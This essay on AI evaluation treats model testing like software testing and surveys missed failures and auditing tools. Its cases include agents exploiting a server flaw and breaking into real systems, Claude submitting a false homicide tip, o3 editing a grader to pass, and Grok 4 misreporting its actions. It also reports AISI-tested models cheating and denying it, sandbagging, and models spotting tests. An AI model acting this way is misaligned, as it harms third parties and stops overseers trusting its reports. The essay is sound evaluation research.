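None of OpenAI's launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that research wasn't yet part of the launch process. The expert testers came closest to identifying the problem, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against good results everywhere else and launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

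The model's sycophancy was an unrecognised failure, because staff had talked to the model at length and users had tried it, so a perfect judge would very probably have caught the problem. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but nobody had turned that rule into a test that could block a launch.

In the blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison compares OpenAI's account of the sycophancy problem to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. Outages are easier to detect because users complain when a service stops working, whereas users in the A/B test were pleased.

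Some invented numbers show how a test like this can mislead. Suppose that 10% of the old model's replies endorse a bad plan, and that the update doubles this to 20%. Users approve of 80% of the replies that endorse their bad plans and 60% of all other replies. Overall approval then rises from 62% to 64%:

old model: 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 60% = 62%

new model: 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 60% = 64%

A crash oracle does not detect wrong answers, but this user test scores them as improvements. Running it on more users would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. The training had also rewarded approval, so the test was likely to favour the behaviour that reward had produced.

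### A murder tip in the test logs

The next case involved a single action that was easy to recognise as wrong, but nobody looked at it for more than two months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on real websites:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
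- submitting a sensitive form
- getting around a restriction on data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits on a tool for fetching web pages

In one case of the first kind, Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on a university's server for a scientific analysis but couldn't reach it. It found a script on the server that would return any file, and used it to download the script's own code. It then found a flaw in that code and used the flaw to run commands. In a case of the third kind, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying.

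Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026 it came to a page about an unsolved murder, with a Philadelphia police form for sending in tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

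According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They didn't rule out submitting forms. A check that followed this list could easily have let the false murder tip through, though a strict reader might call the tip destructive. Whoever wrote the instructions apparently hadn't thought of this case, and the rule for it was missing, much like the end-of-string check in the web address decoder.

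The police website marked the tip as spam and didn't forward it. This kept the tip out of the investigation but didn't alert anyone to what the model had done. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports. That was 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the delay unacceptable.

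The log already contained the failure, so better prompts would not have helped. A perfect judge reading the log on the night of 18 July would have caught it.

Anthropic attributes most of the website cases to persistence, meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. Anthropic thinks the tip was example content for the task, not an attempt to mislead anyone. These explanations matter for judging how dangerous the model is, but they don't make the testing any better. The company has cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Its new tools blocked all the cases in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases.

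### Transcripts that nobody had searched

A judge can recognise a failure only in the transcripts it receives. This limit caused another delay, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. In four security exercises, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access.

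Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. It used an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, but the agent missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while gathering material for the evaluator METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

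The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken one person more than 17 years of nonstop reading at one minute each. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

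The other 472 million transcripts went no further than the first stage. That is reasonable in a search for break-ins over the internet, but the result is weak evidence about misbehaviour that leaves no web address behind. Anthropic published these results on 9 September, 19 days before it found the police tip. The search either didn't include that run, missed the tip, or treated it as less serious. Anthropic considers the tip much less severe than the break-ins, so the two reports don't contradict each other.

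### Benchmarks that accept wrong work

The logs record what these models did, and people could read them later. But a benchmark usually reduces each attempt to a pass or a fail, and people may then see only the total score.

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project. The model writes a patch, and the benchmark checks it by running tests from the project. Tests like these can accept bad repairs. For example, the patched web-server function would pass tests that checked only for a crash.

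If a model correctly fixes a share t of the bugs, and the tests accept a share w of its wrong patches, then

score = t + (1 − t)w

This assumes that the tests never reject a correct patch. With t at 60% and w at 20%, the score is 68%, so about one in eight passing patches is wrong. Another model might fix 64% of the bugs but get only 5% of its wrong patches past the tests. It would score about 66% and rank lower, although it fixes more bugs.

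This error is easier to correct than a red-teaming judge's misses because it isn't rare. In the first example, a random sample of 200 passing patches would contain about 24 wrong ones, enough for a rough estimate. Reviewers still have to agree on what counts as wrong. A maintainer may reject a patch that fixes the bug but is hard to read, which is a different problem from a patch that gives wrong answers.

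Some benchmarks can reward doing nothing. For example, a benchmark for customer-service agents might check whether the company's database is correct at the end of each task. If customers ask for something the rules forbid in a quarter of the tasks, the database should stay the same in those tasks. An agent that does nothing would pass all of them and score 25%. Testers can discover this by running such an agent, much as programmers look for pseudo-tested methods.

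Models can also reach the right answer in a way that the task doesn't allow. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated. Most of them didn't admit it when asked, so asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. A benchmark that checks only the final answer may give a cheating model full marks.

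### When the model suspects a test

A perfect judge would have caught all of these failures, but it can't catch behaviour that never appears in testing. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that newer models can often detect when they are being tested. They may then give the answers that evaluators expect.

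AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports the highest figure. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. That leaves few cases in which the model clearly had no such suspicion, though a model can consider the possibility without believing it, or believe it and still behave normally.

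If a is the share of tests in which a model suspects a test, f₁ its failure rate when it does and f₀ its failure rate when it doesn't, then

measured failure rate = a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₀

In an extreme, invented case, a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests, the measured failure rate is 0.4%. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, its real failure rate is 10%, which is 25 times as high. Even a perfect judge would report 0.4%, because the model misbehaved in only that share of the tests.

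To use this formula, testers need to know how suspicion affects behaviour. Anthropic has measured part of this by examining models' internal activity during its automated audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that these scores don't show whether awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

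Suspicion could make a model behave worse. In a July 2026 AISI exercise, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one attack, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

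Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why the model attacked. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated, so a false belief may have caused the attacks. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic found something similar in one of its own incidents. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but still took offensive actions.

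Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the investigations of the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from awareness of the test. If it came from training, the developers have at least partly repaired the fault, but if it came from awareness, the fault may still be there, untriggered, and the test results would look just as clean.

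### Sorting the cases by condition

The four conditions for catching a software fault have rough equivalents in AI evaluation:

1. **Reach:** the test puts the model in a situation where the bad behaviour could occur.
2. **Infect:** the model's internal processing goes wrong, for example by treating real people as simulated.
3. **Propagate:** the model says or does something wrong as a result.
4. **Reveal:** a judge, a person or some other check recognises it.

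Reach fits AI models least well, because a model has no faulty line for a tester to watch for. Infect is also hard to observe, because nobody has a correct internal state to compare with the actual one. The last two conditions fit better.

| Case | What happened in testing | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Staff and users talked to the model before launch | Reveal |
| False police tip | The tip was in the logs for 72 days | Reveal |
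| Other actions on websites | The models completed them on live sites | Reveal, at least at the time |
| January break-in | The first search missed the transcript | Reveal |
| Wrong patches that pass | The benchmark's tests accept the patch | Reveal |
| Doing nothing | The final database looks correct | Reveal |
| Cheating on AISI's tasks | AISI looked for it and found it | None |
| AISI's July incident | Nine of 43 runs went out of bounds | None, but the test affected real people |
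| Good behaviour under suspicion | The model may have held back | Infect or propagate, if there is a fault |

The wrong patches could go in two rows, because both the patch and the model are being tested. The project's tests check the patch, and may miss its mistake because they lack the input that would expose it. The benchmark tests the model, which did fail by writing a wrong patch, but the benchmark's oracle accepted the patch as correct.

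Most of the cases in this section failed the reveal condition, whereas most of the memory bugs that language models found in old software failed the infect condition. Unrecognised failures are not necessarily the more common problem in AI, but they leave evidence in logs, so people can find and report them later. An untriggered fault leaves nothing in the test records and may be discovered only if the model misbehaves in use. The search for memory errors skewed the software list towards untriggered faults.

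### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Testers can recognise some failures without a complete specification. AI models lack one, but so do most ordinary programs, and testers manage with partial oracles. A witness statement from a model that saw nothing is clearly false, and in the GPT-4o case the relevant rule was written down. The lack of a complete specification is a stronger objection to comparing AI models with software in borderline cases, such as the translated sentence about the pleasures of smoking, where people may never agree on the right label.

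A related difference is that a software bug is usually a mistake in particular lines of code that a programmer can repair, whereas OpenAI describes no single mistake of that kind. Several changes that each looked useful appear to have caused the problem in combination, so testing each one separately couldn't have ruled it out. Software can fail this way too, as it did when the two compiler optimisations conflicted only when run together, but engineers could trace that failure step by step.

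Models also give different answers to the same prompt. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of AISI's runs, so a tester who ran the exercise only five times would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong:

(34/43)⁵ ≈ 0.31

This fits the comparison quite well, because the four conditions were probabilities from the start. But it makes repairs harder to confirm. If a program crashes on a particular file, developers can check the repair by running the program on that file again. With a model, even 43 clean runs would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

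Failures can also be a matter of degree. The GPT-4o problem was a shift across many conversations, and one encouraging reply isn't a bug, so an oracle that only returns true or false for each reply may have nothing to flag. Testers can instead compare two versions of the model on the same prompts. If the share of replies that endorse a bad plan rose from 10% to 20%, as in the invented example, about 200 replies from each version would usually be enough to detect the change, provided the judge was accurate. OpenAI's A/B test compared two versions, but it measured users' approval.

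The objection that a model may detect a test is the hardest to answer, because ordinary programs rarely behave differently when tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars were an exception, with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. But people had written that rule into the code, where an investigator could find it. A model can pick up such a tendency in training without anyone intending it, and it may respond to details that the testers never noticed. According to AIAIAI.FYI, these clues can include inconsistent data or unrealistic replies from the tools in a test environment. Adding thousands of prompts to the same environment would not remove them.

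## Stronger oracles for AI behaviour, 2023 to 2026

Most of the failures AI companies missed in testing were already in their records, so a better oracle could have caught them. Since 2023, researchers have been developing partial oracles for AI models. These oracles can reject some bad behaviour without a full description of good behaviour.

### Answers that can't all be right

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked how people could find mistakes in a model that is better at a task than they are. They proposed looking for contradictions, as metamorphic relations do in software. A check has this form:

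if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds for the inputs, then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) must hold for the outputs

Here f(x) is the model's output for input x, and P and Q are rules a person can verify. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup but a 40% chance of getting past the group stage. A team can't win without getting past the group stage, so at least one forecast is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

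The first system tested was Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. It rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In another test, Leela put Black's chances at 68%, then at 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

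Serious contradictions were rare, so the search method mattered too. With Leela on a stronger setting, an algorithm that repeatedly modified the most inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many serious contradictions as random sampling.

Fluri and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to forecast future events. The table shows how often the forecasts broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together.

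| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question must not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Some totals can only rise over time, and some records can only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

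The instruction nearly eliminated the contradictions it was aimed at, but the other two results got slightly worse. Each rise amounts to only about five questions, so it may be chance. Still, nothing suggests that fixing one kind of contradiction made the model more consistent in general. A developer who trains a model to pass a particular check can therefore no longer treat that check as good evidence about the rest. (The high figures for Bayes' rule partly reflect a stricter threshold. The researchers took the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of just over 0.04 counted as bad.)

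A consistency check can't detect a model that is consistently wrong. Suppose a tester asks a model to rate the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the model rates it higher as the user's own, at least one rating is wrong. This check could have caught some of the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update, but a model that praised every plan equally would pass.

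The rule also has to be right, because two questions that look like paraphrases may describe slightly different events, and a model can then correctly give different answers. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but warn that some may still differ in meaning.

### Right once and right every time

Another way to use repeated questions is to require every answer to be correct. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions.

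The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%.

Independent errors would explain much of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. At 96% accuracy the figure is 85%, and at 98% it is 92%. But a model that always failed the same 3% of families would still score 97% on the stricter measure. The results suggest that errors are scattered across many families, so one correct answer doesn't show that the model can be relied on for that task.

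The scores aren't typical of easy questions, because each family started from a prompt that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found a similar problem in older benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the typical model got 94% right. But 18% of its correct answers became wrong under at least one rewording, and 64% of its wrong answers became right under at least one. The result on the original wording differed from the result on most rewordings for only 3.4% of questions, so asking each question once gives a fair overall score even though it is a poor test of any particular question.

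Both benchmarks depend on known correct answers. Most of a model's responses to users have no answer key, but testers can still repeat and reword a prompt to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### What an agent changed

A model acting as an agent can misreport what it did. xAI's Grok 4 did this more than any other model in the tests in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026). It took actions nobody had asked for, then misrepresented them when questioned.

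A better oracle compares the environment before and after the agent's work. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to cancel order 17, and the agent says it has. The tester can check the status of order 17, or compare the whole database with what it should now contain.

| What the agent did | Checking order 17 | Comparing the whole database |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled order 17 | Pass | Pass |
| Nothing | Fail | Fail |
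| Cancelled orders 17 and 18 | Pass | Fail |
| Cancelled order 17 with a manager's stolen password | Pass | Pass |

Neither check relies on the agent's reply being accurate. Comparing the whole database also catches damage that nobody thought to test for, but only if the damage is in the database, so it would miss an email sent to the wrong customer.

Unlike the other rows, the last row fails only because the agent reached the correct final state in the wrong way. To catch this, the tester needs a record of the agent's actions and a rule about which ones it may take.

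An agent may also change the check itself. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a program for a coding contest problem. The model noticed that its code shared a software library with the grader, and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. The tester should keep the check, and the saved copy of the original state, somewhere the agent can't write to.

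### Written rules as oracles

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is a constitution for Claude. A tester can use such a document as an oracle by giving a judge the relevant passage and a transcript, and asking whether the model complied. This method can detect failures that leave no trace in a database, such as flattery. It can also cover cases nobody predicted. For example, a general rule against lying would have covered the false murder tip.

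Both documents changed in 2026 in ways that make them harder to check mechanically. The constitution Anthropic published in January replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules only for some high-stakes cases. In October OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, such as honesty and human agency, and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's reason was that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. A judge evaluating the model's behaviour in those cases needs the same judgement, and two judges may reasonably disagree.

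Disagreements between model judges can help locate the ambiguous parts of a specification, much as differential testing uses disagreement between programs. The tester first has to rule out chance. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) had several models score each of 50 transcripts five times. Scores from Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied a lot for some behaviours. If one judge's scores vary between runs, its disagreement with another judge may be noise. If both judges are consistent and still disagree, they are probably applying different interpretations of the rule, and its writers should clarify it.

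Gupta and colleagues also looked at the few transcripts that a person and Claude Opus 4.1 had scored very differently. They found no systematic error by the model. Some transcripts were highly technical, and others contained borderline behaviour that the person and the model had interpreted differently. Rewriting the rule would help only with the borderline cases.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement among three judges separately for each behaviour. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. A low value for one behaviour and high values for the others would suggest that the definition of that behaviour needs work.

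A benchmark task is a small specification and can have the same problem. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), an AI auditor reads two to four attempts at each task, including both successes and failures where possible. It must cite specific steps and decide whether a failure came from the task's design, the agent's weakness or the test equipment. When a second model audited 74 tasks, it rejected none that the main auditor had accepted. This suggests the main auditor was stricter, but the comparison can't reveal a bad task that both accepted.

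### Models that question other models

The oracles so far need someone to choose the test. An auditing agent is a model that designs the test as well. Anthropic's Petri, which the company released in October 2025, uses three models:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, such as a suggestion to see whether the model will hide a mistake.
2. The auditor turns it into a scenario and plays the user and any tools that the target model calls. It can go back and try a different approach.
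3. The target responds over many turns.
4. The judge reads the whole transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception.

The judge reads the whole transcript, so it can compare what the target did early on with what it later told the user. This comparison revealed Grok 4's false accounts of its own actions. But Petri's auditor usually makes up the tool results, so there is no real database to inspect afterwards.

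The second version, from January 2026, had 181 seed instructions. Two auditors used each one on every target, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored each transcript, for a total of 1,086 sets of scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best among the models available at the time.

That version also included changes meant to make the tests harder to recognise. Another model checked each of the auditor's messages and sent back any that seemed implausible to be rewritten, and researchers revised the seed instructions by hand. Together the changes reduced how often Claude models wrote that they were being tested by a median of 47.3%. But some targets also took fewer unrequested actions, probably because the opportunities for bad behaviour had become so subtle that the targets missed them. In those cases the more realistic test no longer met the reach condition.

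*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the third version came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software it uses in real deployments. According to Meridian Labs, the target sees its real system prompt (the standing instructions from its developer) and its real tools, so it has fewer invented details to notice.

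Petri explores a model's behaviour broadly, whereas Bloom measures one behaviour in depth. A researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom works out how it might appear, generates scenarios, runs them and scores each transcript from 1 to 10. Its main metric is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Scores from its best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. Gupta and colleagues note that they refined the judge's instructions partly by studying Claude models' mistakes, which probably helped Claude in this comparison.

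Auditors can also read records of an agent's past work. Hall and Thompson tested five models as auditors on transcripts that people at the evaluator METR had labelled. With the threshold set to flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately doing badly to hide an ability).

These rates are high enough to estimate how common bad behaviour is, but anyone trying to find every case would have to sort through many false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 transcripts contained sandbagging, the auditor would catch about 8 and raise about 500 false alarms. Most of the sandbagging examples were also artificial. Researchers had told a model to sabotage its task, then edited the instruction out of its reasoning.

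### Planting flaws to test the auditor

If an auditor finds nothing wrong with a model, the model may still have a flaw that the auditor missed. Researchers can estimate how often auditors miss flaws by planting some and checking whether the auditors find them, just as mutation testing plants bugs in code to check whether a test suite catches them.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal and had four teams of people investigate it without knowing the goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. The goal was a form of reward hacking, meaning getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so later studies mostly use AI auditors.

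Gupta and colleagues instructed Claude models to show one of ten odd behaviours and hid the instructions from Bloom. Bloom clearly distinguished nine of the altered models from the originals. The exception was self-promotion, where the original model already promoted itself about as much as the altered one, so the altered model was in effect an equivalent mutant.

A test of an auditor should also include models without a planted flaw, because an auditor that flagged every model would catch every flawed one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent audited five models together. They identified all three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag the two harmless ones. Five models is a small sample, and the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing.

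AuditBench is the largest of these tests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in models, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on invented documents describing tests in which the behaviour had appeared. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

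The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any were right. The table shows some of the results.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| A helper that starts documents for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
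| A helper that writes the first words of the target's reply | 51.6% |

The three helpers are models that generate many varied prompts. Without a helper, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator could have used text completion on its own, it never did.

AuditBench contains both kinds of miss. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this flaw by chatting, because nothing prompted it to pose as an Anthropic researcher and trigger the behaviour. When a helper had the target model write user messages, the messages came from invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed up on this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

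Another model became more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator wrongly guessed that the behaviour was sycophancy. More conversations would not have helped, because the failure was already on record.

The score doesn't count false alarms, a weakness it shares with mutation scores. An investigator can make nine false accusations and still succeed if the tenth is correct, but in a real audit someone would have to check all ten.

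### How natural are planted flaws?

These success rates apply to real models only if planted flaws are about as hard to find as natural ones. In AuditBench, the same behaviours were much harder to find when they were planted differently. Investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviours from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned them from conversations and had the stronger training.

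Sheshadri and colleagues think natural flaws may be harder to find. They planted each behaviour with a short, narrow round of training, which changes a small and readable part of a model's internal processing. A tendency that develops gradually throughout training may not produce such a change. The investigator also knew there was something to find, which an auditor checking a new model would not know.

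Other differences make the planted flaws harder to detect than some natural ones. Nobody trained GPT-4o to deny its sycophancy, and OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off during ordinary conversations. Haiku 4.5, the investigator, is a small model by late 2026 standards, and a stronger model might use the same tools better.

Mutation testing assumes that real mistakes are small. Auditors have no similar assumption to rely on, so a detection rate of 58% doesn't mean that an audit finds 58% of a new model's flaws. Comparing tools is more useful, but the results also depend on how the flaws were planted. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

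### Evidence from inside the model

A model that hides a behaviour in conversation might still reveal it in its activations, the numbers that its neurons pass to one another while it works. Sheshadri and colleagues tested several ways of reading or changing them:

- **Sparse autoencoders** separate the activations into features that people can label, such as "AI regulation".
- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.
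- **Steering** adds numbers to the activations to push the model towards a quality such as honesty.
- **The logit lens** translates activations from the middle of the network into the words that the model seems to be about to produce.

On the easiest group of models, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points.

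The best case was a model that argued against laws regulating AI. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that only wrote prompts.

Figures are much higher for some narrower tasks. Zhou and colleagues' jailbreak detector was about 94% accurate, but it only had to detect a known type of attack. An auditor searching for an unknown flaw has to guess what to look for. In AuditBench, a sparse autoencoder picked up features related to programming contests in the model that faked its solutions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested whether the solutions were fake.

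Reading activations can also produce false evidence. Steering a model towards honesty made it report problems it didn't have. The investigator followed up on these false reports, and its success rate fell to 22.3%, the lowest reported for any single tool.

In the successful cases, the investigator formed a hypothesis from the activations and confirmed it by prompting the target until the behaviour appeared. This works only if prompting can elicit the behaviour. If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, the activations may be the only evidence, leaving the tester no independent way to confirm the hypothesis.

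### Checking the checker

Most of these oracles contain a language model, and another model often evaluates it. In AuditBench, a classifier checks whether any of the investigator's guesses matches the planted behaviour. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), two models score the auditor's behaviour in Petri transcripts instead of the target's.

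Checkers can fail by refusing to answer. Of the 893 transcripts in that study, Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126, or 14%, and GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. Most of those Opus 5 declined concerned cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hall and Thompson had to leave out two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, because both refused to label the transcripts. An oracle like this gives no verdict on some of the most dangerous subjects. If a tester drops the unrated transcripts, the average may look better than it should.

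*Audit tools of the trade* reports that an automated auditor's results can also depend on the context it receives. Gupta and colleagues found that changing the model that ran their scenarios could change the results substantially. For the "increasingly excitable" behaviour, most models produced a gap of about 6 points between the altered target and the original, while GPT-5 produced a gap of 1. A tester using only GPT-5 might have concluded that the two targets were nearly the same.

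METR faced all of this in August 2026, when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack carried out by a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so METR had other AI agents read them, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warnings that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that the investigators might not have noticed if their own agents had been deceiving them.

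People can check a sample of an auditor's verdicts, and researchers can plant flaws to see whether it misses problems they already know how to create. Neither method tests well for a blind spot that the auditor shares with the model it audits. Hall and Thompson have begun to study the related question of whether a model will faithfully audit another model from the same company, but they don't yet have results.
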